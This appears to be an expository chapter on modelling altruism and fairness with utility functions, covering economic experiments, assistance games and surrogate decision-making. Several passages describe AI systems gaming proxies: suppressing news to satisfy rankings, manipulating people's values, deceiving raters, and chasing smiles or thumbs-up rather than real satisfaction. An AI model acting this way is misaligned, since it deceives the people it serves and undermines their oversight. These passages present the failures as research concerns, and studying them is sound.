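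A dictator with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2 makes the same choices in both versions of the dictator game as the inequality-averse dictator. They differ when choosing between $8 each and $7.50 for themselves with $12 for the recipient. The inequality-averse dictator values the second option at 7.5 − 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.9, which is less than 8, and takes the equal split. The dictator with ρ and σ values it at 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.4, and so gives up 50 cents to give the recipient $4 more, even though the two would be equally well off under the equal split.

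Charness and Rabin collected 1,697 decisions from 467 people in 29 small games. About half of the subjects made sacrifices of this kind when doing so cost them little and raised the total. Subjects also made choices that hurt the other person without benefiting themselves, more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced it. In the ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer both reduces inequality and punishes the proposer, so we cannot tell from these rejections which of the two the responder wanted. With θ = 0.5, a responder facing the $2 offer puts a weight of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on the proposer's money. Accepting then has a utility of 1.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.4, so this responder also rejects.

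A 1995 experiment by Sally Blount helps separate the two explanations. Some responders knew that a random device had set the offer, and others knew that the proposer had chosen it. Responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen, but some rejected unequal offers even from the random device. So punishment seems to matter a good deal, and at least a few people dislike getting less than the other player, whatever the cause. No function of m and y alone can explain the difference between the two conditions, because the payoffs were the same in both.

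### Caring about one's share

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, supposed that people care about their own payoff and about their share of the total, s = m/(m + y). For a given payoff, a person is happiest with an equal share, and each further step away from equality hurts more than the last. One function of this kind is

u = m − 24(s − ½)².

In the plain version the total is always $12, so s = m/12. Keeping slightly more money raises utility at a rate of 1 per dollar from the money itself and lowers it at a rate of 4(m/12 − ½) per dollar because the split becomes more unequal. The two rates are equal at m = 9, so the dictator gives $3. In the doubled version, the dictator gives about $2.31.

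| Utility function | Plain version: dictator, stranger | Doubled version: dictator, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $12, $0 | $12, $0 |
| Weighted sum (w = 0.4) | $12, $0 | $0, $24 |
| Smaller payoff | $6, $6 | $8, $8 |
| Inequality aversion (α = 0.8, β = 0.4) | $12, $0 | $8, $8 |
| Weight depends on position (ρ = 0.4, σ = 0.2) | $12, $0 | $8, $8 |
| Own share of the total | $9, $3 | $9.69, $4.61 |

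None of these functions fits everybody. In a dictator experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of people gave nothing, about 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, a dictator in the plain version of the game gives half if β is above ½ and nothing if it is below. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data refute this prediction and suggest replacing the straight lines in their function with curves. Bolton and Ockenfels's function can explain the 60%, but not the dictators who give exactly half. Near an equal split, a little more inequality barely reduces the dictator's utility, while an extra cent still adds its full value, so the dictator always keeps more than half.

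### Do people give consistently?

A poor fit might mean that economists have picked the wrong function, or that generous people are not maximising any function of m and y. Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested the second possibility in *Giving According to GARP* by varying the price of giving and checking whether each person's choices contradicted one another.

In one of their decisions, a subject has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed to the other person. In another, the subject also has 60 tokens, but each is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed. Suppose someone takes 50 points and gives 20 in the first decision, then takes 20 and gives 50 in the second. In the second decision, taking 50 points and giving 20 would have taken only 25 + 20 = 45 tokens, leaving 15 left over. Likewise, the division chosen in the second decision would have taken only 45 tokens in the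 first. Each choice therefore implies that the chosen division is better than the other, so no utility function in which more is better can produce both.

The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this, including longer ones. Call A revealed preferred to B if the person chose A when B was affordable, or if a chain of such choices leads from A to B. GARP requires that the person never chooses B when A was affordable with something left over. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that always rises with more could have produced those choices. An economist can therefore test for utility maximisation without guessing the function first.

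Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects were students on economics courses. Most faced eight budgets, and those in the last session faced eleven. To give the other person one point, subjects had to give up between a quarter of a point and four points, depending on the budget. Each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision for each subject, with another subject as the anonymous recipient.

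Only 18 of the 176 subjects violated GARP or one of two related axioms. For most of these, a tiny change to one choice would have removed the contradiction. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious a violation was by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove it, and only three subjects had violations that required more than 5%. The 40 subjects who always kept everything could not have violated GARP, but three of the remaining 136 is still very few.

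The result would mean little if almost any set of choices passed, so Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who chose at random. Of these, 78.1% violated the axioms with eight budgets and 94.7% with eleven.

Some of the 176 subjects fitted a simple function exactly. Of the full group, 22.7% were perfectly selfish, 14.2% always equalised payoffs and 6.2% always maximised the total payoff by giving the tokens to whoever got more for them. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these three types, 47% were closest to selfish, 30% to equal-splitting and 22% to total-maximising. They then used the estimated functions to predict the cooperation rate in one of their earlier experiments, a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They predicted a rate between 6% and 22%, and the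 actual rate was 20%.

### When people prefer less for everyone

Most of the functions above, though not Fehr and Schmidt's, are monotonic in both payoffs: more money for one person is never worse if the other's payoff is unchanged. To look for non-monotonic preferences, Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 subjects in the last session five further decisions. They fixed how many tokens each person would get, and the subject chose a single value for all the tokens, from 0 to 10 cents each. In one decision, the subject had 10 tokens and the other person had 130. At 10 cents a token, the subject would receive $1 and the other person $13. At 6 cents, the subject would receive $0.60 and the other person $7.80.

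Eight of the 34, or 23%, sometimes chose a lower value and so gave up money to make the other person poorer. They did this mostly when they had less than the other person. Only four of the eight made choices that fitted a well-behaved utility function that allows for such jealousy.

In the $1 and $13 case, Fehr and Schmidt's function gives the subject a utility of v(10 − 120α), where v is the value of each token in cents. It therefore predicts that subjects will set v to zero if their α is above 1/12 and to 10 cents if it is below. Only one subject ever chose zero, so nearly all the others would need an α of 1/12 or less. But a responder who rejects $2 out of $12 because of inequality alone must have an α of at least ¼. The two kinds of experiment involved different people, and a curved function might narrow the gap, but the comparison still favours Charness and Rabin's view that rejections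 are largely a response to how the proposer behaved.

### A harder test of consistency

A person who chooses from only eight budgets has few chances to be inconsistent. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 decisions each. The computer drew each budget at random, and the students chose by clicking on a graph of the possible payoffs. Only eight students were fully consistent, and all eight always kept everything for themselves.

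But with so many overlapping budgets, a small slip can produce a violation, so the size of the violations is more informative. Shrinking the budgets by less than 5% was enough to remove every contradiction for 41 students (54%), and less than 10% was enough for 54 students (71%). Only 12 of 25,000 simulated subjects who chose at random met the 10% threshold. They needed a reduction of 40% on average. With eight random budgets instead of 50, the average was only 9%, which suggests that Andreoni and Miller's threshold of 5% was not very demanding. Most of the students, but by no means all, were therefore close to maximising some utility function.

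Fifty decisions are also enough to estimate a separate function for each person. Fisman and colleagues used

u = (am^r + (1 − a)y^r)^(1/r),

where a is the weight on one's own payoff and r describes how the person trades equality against the total. At r = 1 the function is a weighted sum, and as r becomes very negative it approaches the Leontief function. People with r above zero spend more of their budget on the other person when giving is cheap. People with r below zero spend more when giving is expensive, because the other person would otherwise fall far behind.

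Fisman and colleagues estimated the function for 45 students, after excluding those who were too inconsistent or who kept nearly everything. Nine came close to a textbook case, such as pure total-maximising. Of the others, 22 leaned towards raising the total and 14 towards reducing differences. This agrees with Charness and Rabin's finding that more people care about the total than about equality, but it also means no single function can describe a typical giver.

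### Consistent choices and hidden motives

A person who equalises payoffs on every budget maximises min(m, y), the smaller of the two payoffs, whether they do so out of concern for the stranger, fear of looking greedy or the warm glow of giving. When Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, they mean that generous choices are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.

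The functions also describe people in a particular setting. When each point given up gave the other person one point, Andreoni and Miller's subjects gave away 23% on average. In two other experiments, which were double-blind so that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, average giving was 9.2% and 15%. People also cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when it is called the "community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street Game". Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the friendlier name makes people expect more cooperation from others, in which case their preferences over payoffs may not have changed. That explanation cannot work for the dictator game, where the other person makes no decision.

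Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), found a more awkward inconsistency. Participants in their dictator games chose between two options, and in some versions they could remain uncertain about how their choice would affect the other person. When they could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, many chose not to, and fair behaviour became significantly less common. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a comment with the same title, using a double-blind design that also controlled for other explanations.

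Someone whose utility depends only on m and y has no reason to avoid free information. Suppose option A pays the dictator $7 and option B pays $6. One of the options pays the stranger $8 and the other pays $2, and each is equally likely to be the generous one. For a weighted-sum dictator with w = 0.4, choosing A without looking has an expected utility of

½(0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8) + ½(0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2) = 6.2.

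A dictator who looks will choose A if A is generous, for a utility of 7.4, and B if B is generous, for a utility of 6.8. The average is 7.1, so looking is better. A selfish dictator would not care whether to look, because they would take A either way, but they would also take A when the payoffs are visible from the start. People who choose fairly when they know the consequences, but prefer not to know when they have the choice, are not maximising any function of the two payoffs.

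Dictators who choose not to learn how their decision affects the stranger may still be maximising a utility function. Fehr and Schmidt, in a later handbook chapter, describe a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people have some real concern for others but also want to appear generous, both to other people and to themselves. If taking the extra dollar reflects badly on people only if they know what it does to the stranger, then someone who cares about self-respect may be willing to stay ignorant. The utility function then has to include what the dictator knows as well as who gets what.

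### When two people care about each other

So far y has been an amount of money. But someone who cares about a friend usually wants the friend's life to go well by the friend's own standards, and this may depend in turn on how well the first person's life is going. Two people who dine together might each enjoy the evening more because the other is enjoying it, which seems to start an endless loop.

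Let a be what Ann gets from her own meal and b what Ben gets from his, and suppose that

u_A = a + c·u_B and u_B = b + d·u_A,

where c and d are positive numbers that measure how much each cares about the other. Putting the second equation into the first gives u_A = a + cb + cd·u_A, and so

u_A = (a + cb)/(1 − cd) and u_B = (b + da)/(1 − cd).

With a = 6, b = 4 and c = d = ½, Ann's utility is 8/0.75, or about 10.67, and Ben's is 7/0.75, or about 9.33. Following the loop gives the same result for Ann. She starts with 6 from her own meal and 2 from Ben's. Her 8 raises Ben's utility by 4, which raises hers by 2, and the next round adds 0.5. Each round adds cd = ¼ as much as the one before, so the sum 8 + 2 + 0.5 + … converges to about 10.67.

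If cd is 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink and the sum has no limit. The two equations usually have no solution when cd is exactly 1. They can still have one if cd is larger, but it makes no sense. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, give the example of c = d = 2, where Ann's utility is −(a + 2b)/3, so a better meal for either of them makes both worse off.

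The condition applies to the product of c and d because their individual values depend on the units in which we measure each person's utility. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 10, c must fall to a tenth of its value to keep Ann's preferences the same, and d becomes ten times as large, so the product does not change.

As long as cd is below 1, dividing by 1 − cd multiplies Ann's utilities by a positive constant, which doesn't change her ranking of outcomes. She therefore ranks evenings by the weighted sum a + cb, however much Ben cares about her. So for two people with functions of this form, counting Ben's whole utility gives the same rankings as counting only what he gets from his own meal. This partly answers David Bell and Ralph Keeney, who argued that the first method counts some benefits twice and that Ann's function should use the second.

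With three people, the two kinds of concern can differ. If Ann cares about Ben's whole utility, and Ben cares about his sister Carol, then Ann has a reason to help Carol even if they have never met. She has no such reason if she cares only about what Ben gets from his own meal. Larger groups also need a stricter condition than cd < 1, because concern can pass through several people before returning to the first. Simon and colleagues report that Theodore Bergstrom reached a similar result in 1999 for generations who care about one another, but he also required a condition that rules out solutions in which everyone's good fortune makes everyone worse off.

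People who care about each other can still disagree about what to do. Suppose one restaurant would give Ann 6 units of enjoyment and Ben 2, and another would give Ann 3 and Ben 6. If c = d = ½, each counts the other's enjoyment at half the weight of their own. Ann then values the first restaurant at 6 + 1 = 7 and the second at 3 + 3 = 6, so she prefers the first. Ben values the first at 2 + 3 = 5 and the second at 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, so he prefers the second.

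## How can an agent aim at satisfaction it cannot feel?

In the restaurant example, Ann's utility depended partly on how much Ben enjoyed his meal. But Ann can't feel Ben's enjoyment. She can only infer it from his expression and what he says.

Expected-utility theory allows an agent to aim at satisfaction it cannot feel, because an outcome can include what goes on in someone else's mind. To choose, the agent needs beliefs about which outcome each option will bring, but none of the axioms requires it to find out afterwards what happened.

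### Outcomes the agent never observes

Suppose a child is seriously ill in a besieged city, and the child's parent, who lives abroad, can afford only one of two acts. In Act A, the parent pays a smuggler to bring in medicine, which gives the child an 80% chance of being well, but no news will ever reach the parent. In Act B, the parent pays a hypnotist, who will leave the parent certain that the child is well, with no memory of the session, while the child's chance of being well stays at 10%.

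If the parent's utility is 1 when the child is well and 0 otherwise, then

EU(A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

EU(B) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

and the parent buys the medicine. Now suppose instead that utility equals the parent's later confidence that the child is well. After A, that confidence stays at 0.8. After B it is 1, so the parent goes to the hypnotist.

Either way, the parent maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs about what each act will do. The parent who buys the medicine judges the hypnotist by their current belief that the child will probably not recover, not by what they would believe after the session.

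Most parents would care about both their child's health and their own peace of mind. If a parent gives weight k to peace of mind and 1 − k to the child's health, A is still worth 0.8, and B is worth 0.1(1 − k) + k = 0.1 + 0.9k. The parent buys the medicine as long as k is below 7/9, or about 0.78, even if that means giving more weight to peace of mind than to the child's health.

An egoist could reply that the parent refuses the hypnotist only because the minutes between agreeing and forgetting would be unbearable. Sober and Wilson thought hedonists could answer in the same way a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974, about a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person using it would float in a tank with electrodes in their brain and think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug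 in for life, and concluded that they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

Some of the reluctance may come from attachment to the life one already has. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they were already in such a machine, only about half wanted to leave. A utility function can represent a preference for leaving or for staying.

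Harsanyi argued similarly, without the machine, that people do not want to live in a fool's paradise even if they could not tell it from the real thing. They want others really to love and respect them, and love and respect are states of other people's minds. He added that false beliefs are also dangerous because they lead to bad decisions. That danger can't explain why a parent would choose the medicine, since a parent who can do nothing more for the child loses nothing by being wrong.

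### Caring about things one can only infer

An agent who cares about more than its own experience is harder to help. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) discusses this difficulty for AI systems that try to learn what people want. People's preferences mostly concern things they infer (latent variables, in statistics), such as whether a smiling person is happy. People also care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet. They can act on this concern without calculating how good the whole world is, because they only need to know how their own actions would change it to choose well.

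Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains an unreported massacre that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it as high as a peaceful world. In another world, journalists have photographed the mass graves, and the person ranks it low. A system that fits these rankings may infer that the person objects to news of massacres, and it could then satisfy that preference by suppressing the news. Wentworth considers having people rank the system's possible actions instead, but people can't foresee all the consequences of those actions.

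If nothing a person does affects some distant stranger, we cannot learn from that person's choices how much they care about the stranger.

Things people care about may also turn out not to exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses the less exotic example of depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition behind many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A helper with this more detailed theory may have no single condition to reduce. It would help less effectively if it used the cruder theory instead, and it would do even worse if it merely convinced people that they were cured.

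Demski suggests that the helper should use whichever model people would trust to track what they care about. A patient may believe that an experienced psychiatrist can judge depression better than the patient can. The patient then wants the psychiatrist's estimate to be true, even where the patient would have guessed differently. If the psychiatrist aimed to match the patient's opinion instead, they could do so by deceiving the patient. Demski's standard still requires people to have some idea of what would count as a better model. Someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing ancestral ghosts may have no such idea, and may need help working out what to value if the ghosts do not exist.

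### Not knowing what someone wants

A helper often understands the options but doesn't know the other person's tastes. Suppose Ann is booking a surprise holiday for Ben. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that he prefers the sea and a 0.4 probability that he prefers the mountains. A holiday that matches his taste is worth 10 to her, and a mismatch is worth 2.

EU(sea) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

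EU(mountains) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

If Ann has to decide now, she should book the sea. If she asks Ben first and he answers truthfully, she can be sure of a match, which is worth 10. Asking is therefore worth up to 10 − 6.8 = 3.2, which decision theorists call the value of information. If asking would lower Ann's utility by more than 3.2, perhaps because she badly wants to surprise him, she should book the sea without asking.

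She might ask Ben's sister Carol instead. If Carol is right 80% of the time, whichever option Ben prefers, following her advice is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Ann gets 6.8 by always booking the sea, so Carol's opinion is worth 1.6. If Carol is right only 60% of the time, following her advice is also worth 6.8, so her opinion is worth nothing, even though she is right more often than not.

Ann may also be able to book first and let Ben correct her. Suppose asking him lowers the outcome's value by 0.5 because it spoils the surprise, and changing the booking later lowers it by 1. Asking first is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Booking the sea and changing it if he objects is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, which is slightly better.

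*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that makes this comparison. It lists several things a user might mean by a request, simulates the user's possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied between 56% and 59% of users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could correct the assistant afterwards, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. Language models played the users in both tasks, so it is less clear how well the method would work with real people, whose answers are vaguer.

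### Assistance games

Ann's problem is a small example of an assistance game, in which an assistant serves a person whose preferences it has to infer. The idea comes from papers by Alan Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. In Ann's case, θ is either "sea" or "mountains" and the reward is 10 or 2.

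The reward depends on the real state of the world and the true θ, so the assistant gains nothing by making the human think things have gone well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards responses that human raters like. Raters can mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, so that method can reward deception.

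Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. Human participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would remove others like them. But the researchers could score the assistant during training because they knew the plan for every house, and it is much harder to write down what someone wants from a holiday or a medical treatment.

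An assistant also has to decide how to read what people do. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. For the first shape, the next block must go at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of ¼, and the person, who does want that shape, puts a block at the side. A literal-minded robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, so that someone who wanted the second shape would choose the side half the time. It raises its probability for the first shape to

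(¼ × 1) / (¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½) = 0.4,

which is still below one half, and it goes on to build the wrong shape. The person had no better move available, so nothing they could have done would have prevented this.

A robot that expects people to choose their actions partly as signals would instead conclude that a block at the side must mean the first shape, because anyone who wanted the second could have made that clear by using the top. Critics worry that such a robot will misread people who are not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

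*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences change. The human's actions must both earn rewards and give the assistant information. The paper presents efficient learning methods whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a class of problems that most computer scientists consider hard turns out to be easy.

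### Whose gain is larger?

An agent who wants to help several people must also compare their gains. Suppose Ann has one concert ticket to give to either Ben or Carol. The ticket would raise Ben's utility by 6 or Carol's by 4, but the unit of each scale is arbitrary, so Ann can't tell from these numbers who would gain more.

Harsanyi proposed to compare people by what he called extended alternatives. An extended alternative combines a person's objective position with that person's own attitudes. Ann should ask whether she would rather be in Ben's position with Ben's tastes or in Carol's position with Carol's tastes. To compare gains, she can consider two lotteries:

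- an equal chance of being Ben with the ticket or Carol without it;
- an equal chance of being Ben without the ticket or Carol with it.

If v is Ann's utility function over extended alternatives, she prefers the first lottery exactly when

v(Ben with) − v(Ben without) > v(Carol with) − v(Carol without).

Her preferences between such lotteries therefore put both gains on one scale.

Ann might get this wrong because she imagines Ben's life through her own tastes. Harsanyi compared her task to that of a historian with strong political views, who can't be perfectly objective but can come reasonably close by trying. He thought that people who made these comparisons would usually reach similar conclusions. But two people could understand exactly what it is like to be Socrates and to be a contented fool, and still disagree about which they would rather be.

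*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) identifies a conflict between three principles that all look reasonable. The first is that if one person's situation is at least as good as another's however a gamble turns out, it is also at least as good before the gamble. The second is that comparisons of a person's prospects should respect that person's preferences. The third is that when there is no risk, people's attitudes to risk shouldn't affect how well off they are.

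To see the conflict, suppose Ben and Carol both prefer more money to less. Each could have either $40 for certain or a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Carol is cautious and finds the two equally good, but Ben prefers the coin flip. By the third principle, Ben and Carol are equally well off when both have $100, both have $40, or both have nothing. By the first principle, they are therefore equally well off with the coin flip. Since the coin flip and the $40 are equally good for Carol, they must also be equally good for Ben. But Ben prefers the coin flip, which violates the second principle. Harsanyi's method gives up the third principle, because it lets attitudes to risk affect how much a certain $40 is worth to each person.

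Ann can be an altruist with a consistent utility function without solving any of this. She only needs to rank "Ben gets the ticket" against "Carol gets the ticket", as completeness requires. If her utility is a weighted sum of theirs, she can adjust the weights to suit whatever units their utilities are measured in. The weights express her own trade-offs and need not measure who gains more. But if Ann wants to give the ticket to whoever would gain more, she can't work out who that is from her own trade-offs. She needs something like Harsanyi's comparison, and so does a government that has to justify its choices to both Ben and Carol.

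### What people want and what is good for them

An altruist helping only one person still has to decide what to aim at. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes two common standards for making decisions for patients who can't decide for themselves. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and best interests means choosing what would most promote the patient's well-being.

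Harsanyi's informed preferences bring the two standards closer when a person is mistaken about the facts, as Ron was about his medicine. The standards are harder to reconcile when the person knows all the facts. During his last, very painful illness, Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly. A helper who cared only about his comfort would have given him the drugs. On Harsanyi's view, Freud's considered judgement determined what was in his interest.

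Harsanyi treated addiction in the same way. A smoker who has thought carefully, wants to quit and seeks help has a real preference for quitting, even if they keep smoking. Others still may not take the cigarettes away. Harsanyi held that people may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but may not use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking.

People who decide for someone else often focus more on that person's well-being than on what that person prefers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of patients' surrogate decision-makers did this. Most of these surrogates were educated white women in the United States, so the figure may not hold for other groups.

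### How well do people guess?

Researchers can test substituted judgment by separately giving patients and their surrogates the same imaginary scenarios. For example, a patient might say whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if they were in a coma, and the surrogate guesses the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them than when they were appointed by law, or when they had discussed the patient's wishes with the patient than when they had not.

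Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It assumes that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

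A high rate of correct guesses about what people want can mean very little if most of them want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a scenario in which 200 patients could accept or refuse a drug for a stroke. Surrogates were right in 96% of cases, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused. A guess, like Carol's advice about the holiday, is useful only if it can improve on what the helper would have done anyway.

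Newer studies have not found much improvement. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland about their partners' end-of-life wishes. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% answered correctly, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. More confident people guessed better, but most people overestimated what they knew.

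It is less clear whether prior discussion helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reviews studies with a median accuracy of 71%. In one of them, from 1994, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, contrary to Shalowitz and colleagues' overall finding. Part of the difficulty may be that people can't set aside their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but also brought in their own views.

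Software might avoid that mistake. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build the first working predictor of this kind. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say it is up to 70.6% accurate, about as accurate as a typical surrogate. They point out that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers. Even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind in the meantime.

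Gifts test the same ability. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), the economist Joel Waldfogel compared what presents cost with what recipients would have paid for them. Kay (2000) recounts in *Waldfogel's unwanted gift* that 86 recipients would have paid an average of $313 for their Christmas gifts, and estimated that the givers had spent about $438. Gifts from grandparents, aunts and uncles lost the most value and gifts from friends lost the least, as one would expect if friends know more about each other's tastes.

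Waldfogel told recipients to leave out sentimental value, so his figures measure how well givers guessed, not how much the gifts meant. In a later survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found that recipients valued their gifts at more than the givers had paid. On Waldfogel's assumptions, a giver can do no better than buy what the recipient would have bought, and giving money achieves that without guessing. Ann could likewise give Ben the money for a holiday and let him choose.

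### Smiles and thanks

Helpers can't observe another person's satisfaction directly, so they rely on signs of it, such as smiles and thanks. These signs are useful evidence, but a helper who aims to produce them can leave the person unsatisfied.

Suppose a nurse thinks a child is equally likely to be well or unwell. A well child smiles with probability 0.9 and an unwell one with probability 0.2. If the child smiles, the probability that the child is well rises to

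(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Suppose the nurse first tells the child to smile for a photograph, and any child, well or not, then smiles with probability 0.95. The smile now provides no evidence, so the probability that the child is well stays at 0.5. A nurse who wants the child to be well gains nothing from the instruction. But if the nurse's utility depended on the smile itself, the nurse would gain from it, because it raises the chance of a smile from 55% to 95%.

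Smiles are usually a good proxy when nobody is trying to produce them, because most come from feeling well. They fail as a proxy when a helper searches for whatever produces the most smiles, since coaxing or flattery may be easier than treatment. Thanks have a further drawback, because people often give them before they know how things will turn out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make this criticism of training AI systems on thumbs-up ratings, which often don't reflect the later effects of a decision.

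A helper who cares about real satisfaction can still go wrong by changing what satisfies the person. Demski warns that a system told to maximise human values may manipulate those values to make them easier to satisfy. Ann could ask Ben what he likes, or she could book a seaside holiday and talk him into liking it. If her utility depends on the tastes he ends up with, both end in a match worth 10. She could rule out the second by counting only the tastes he has now, but then she would see no value in teaching him to love the mountains, even if he would later be glad that she had. To tell teaching from manipulation, she would need a utility function that also depends on how his tastes changed.

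## Can expected utility represent a wish for fair chances?

A parent has two children, Mia and Leo, and one treat that cannot be divided. The parent does not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. The economist Peter Diamond used an example of this kind in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's utilitarianism, and Mark Machina discussed the parent's version in 1989. Many people find the parent's preference reasonable, because the coin toss gives both children a chance.

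If the outcome in which Mia gets the treat has utility 1, and so does the one in which Leo gets it, then

EU(coin) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

The parent should therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and handing over the treat. Assigning different utilities to the two outcomes would not make the toss better than both, because an average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers averaged. The independence axiom leads to the same conclusion. The parent is indifferent between Mia getting the treat and Leo getting it, and should remain so if each outcome is mixed with a 50% chance that Leo gets it. The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second is giving the treat to Leo for certain.

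### Putting the draw into the outcome

The usual solution is to redescribe the outcomes. "Mia gets the treat after a fair draw" and "Mia gets the treat because the parent picked her" become different outcomes, with utilities of, say, 1.2 and 1. With the same utilities for Leo, the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2, compared with 1 for picking either child, and the parent's preference for the toss violates none of the axioms.

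Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, offer a reason why the coin might be worth more. If the options are described by who gets the good on heads and on tails, the parent finds all the outcomes equally good. If they are described by each child's chance of getting the good, the coin gives (½, ½) and the other options give (1, 0) or (0, 1). They suggest that, for many goods, a half-chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If each child's half-chance is worth 0.6 of a treat, the two together are worth 1.2 treats.

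They do not settle whether to count the chances as part of the outcome or to give up the theory's principle that two options are equally good if their results are equally good in every possible case. Counting the chances as part of the outcome has its own problems. *Fairness and risk attitudes* agrees that Diamond's example calls for a careful description of outcomes, but leaves open whether any description can capture the judgement without contradictions. For instance, the axioms apply to every lottery over the new outcomes, including one that gives a 90% chance of "Mia gets the treat after a draw in which both children had an even chance" and a 10% chance of the same outcome for Leo. It is hard to see how anyone could offer the parent that lottery.

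### Why not toss the coin again?

After the coin lands in Mia's favour, the parent still has one treat and two children. If tossing a coin was better than giving Mia the treat before the toss, tossing again might seem better now, and a parent who reasoned this way would keep tossing the coin for ever.

Under the new description, the parent has no reason to toss again. Handing Mia the treat has a utility of 1.2 because a fair draw has taken place, and another toss would also lead to 1.2. If ignoring the result would be unfair to Mia, the outcomes of a second toss might be worth only 0.9, and the parent would have a reason not to toss again.

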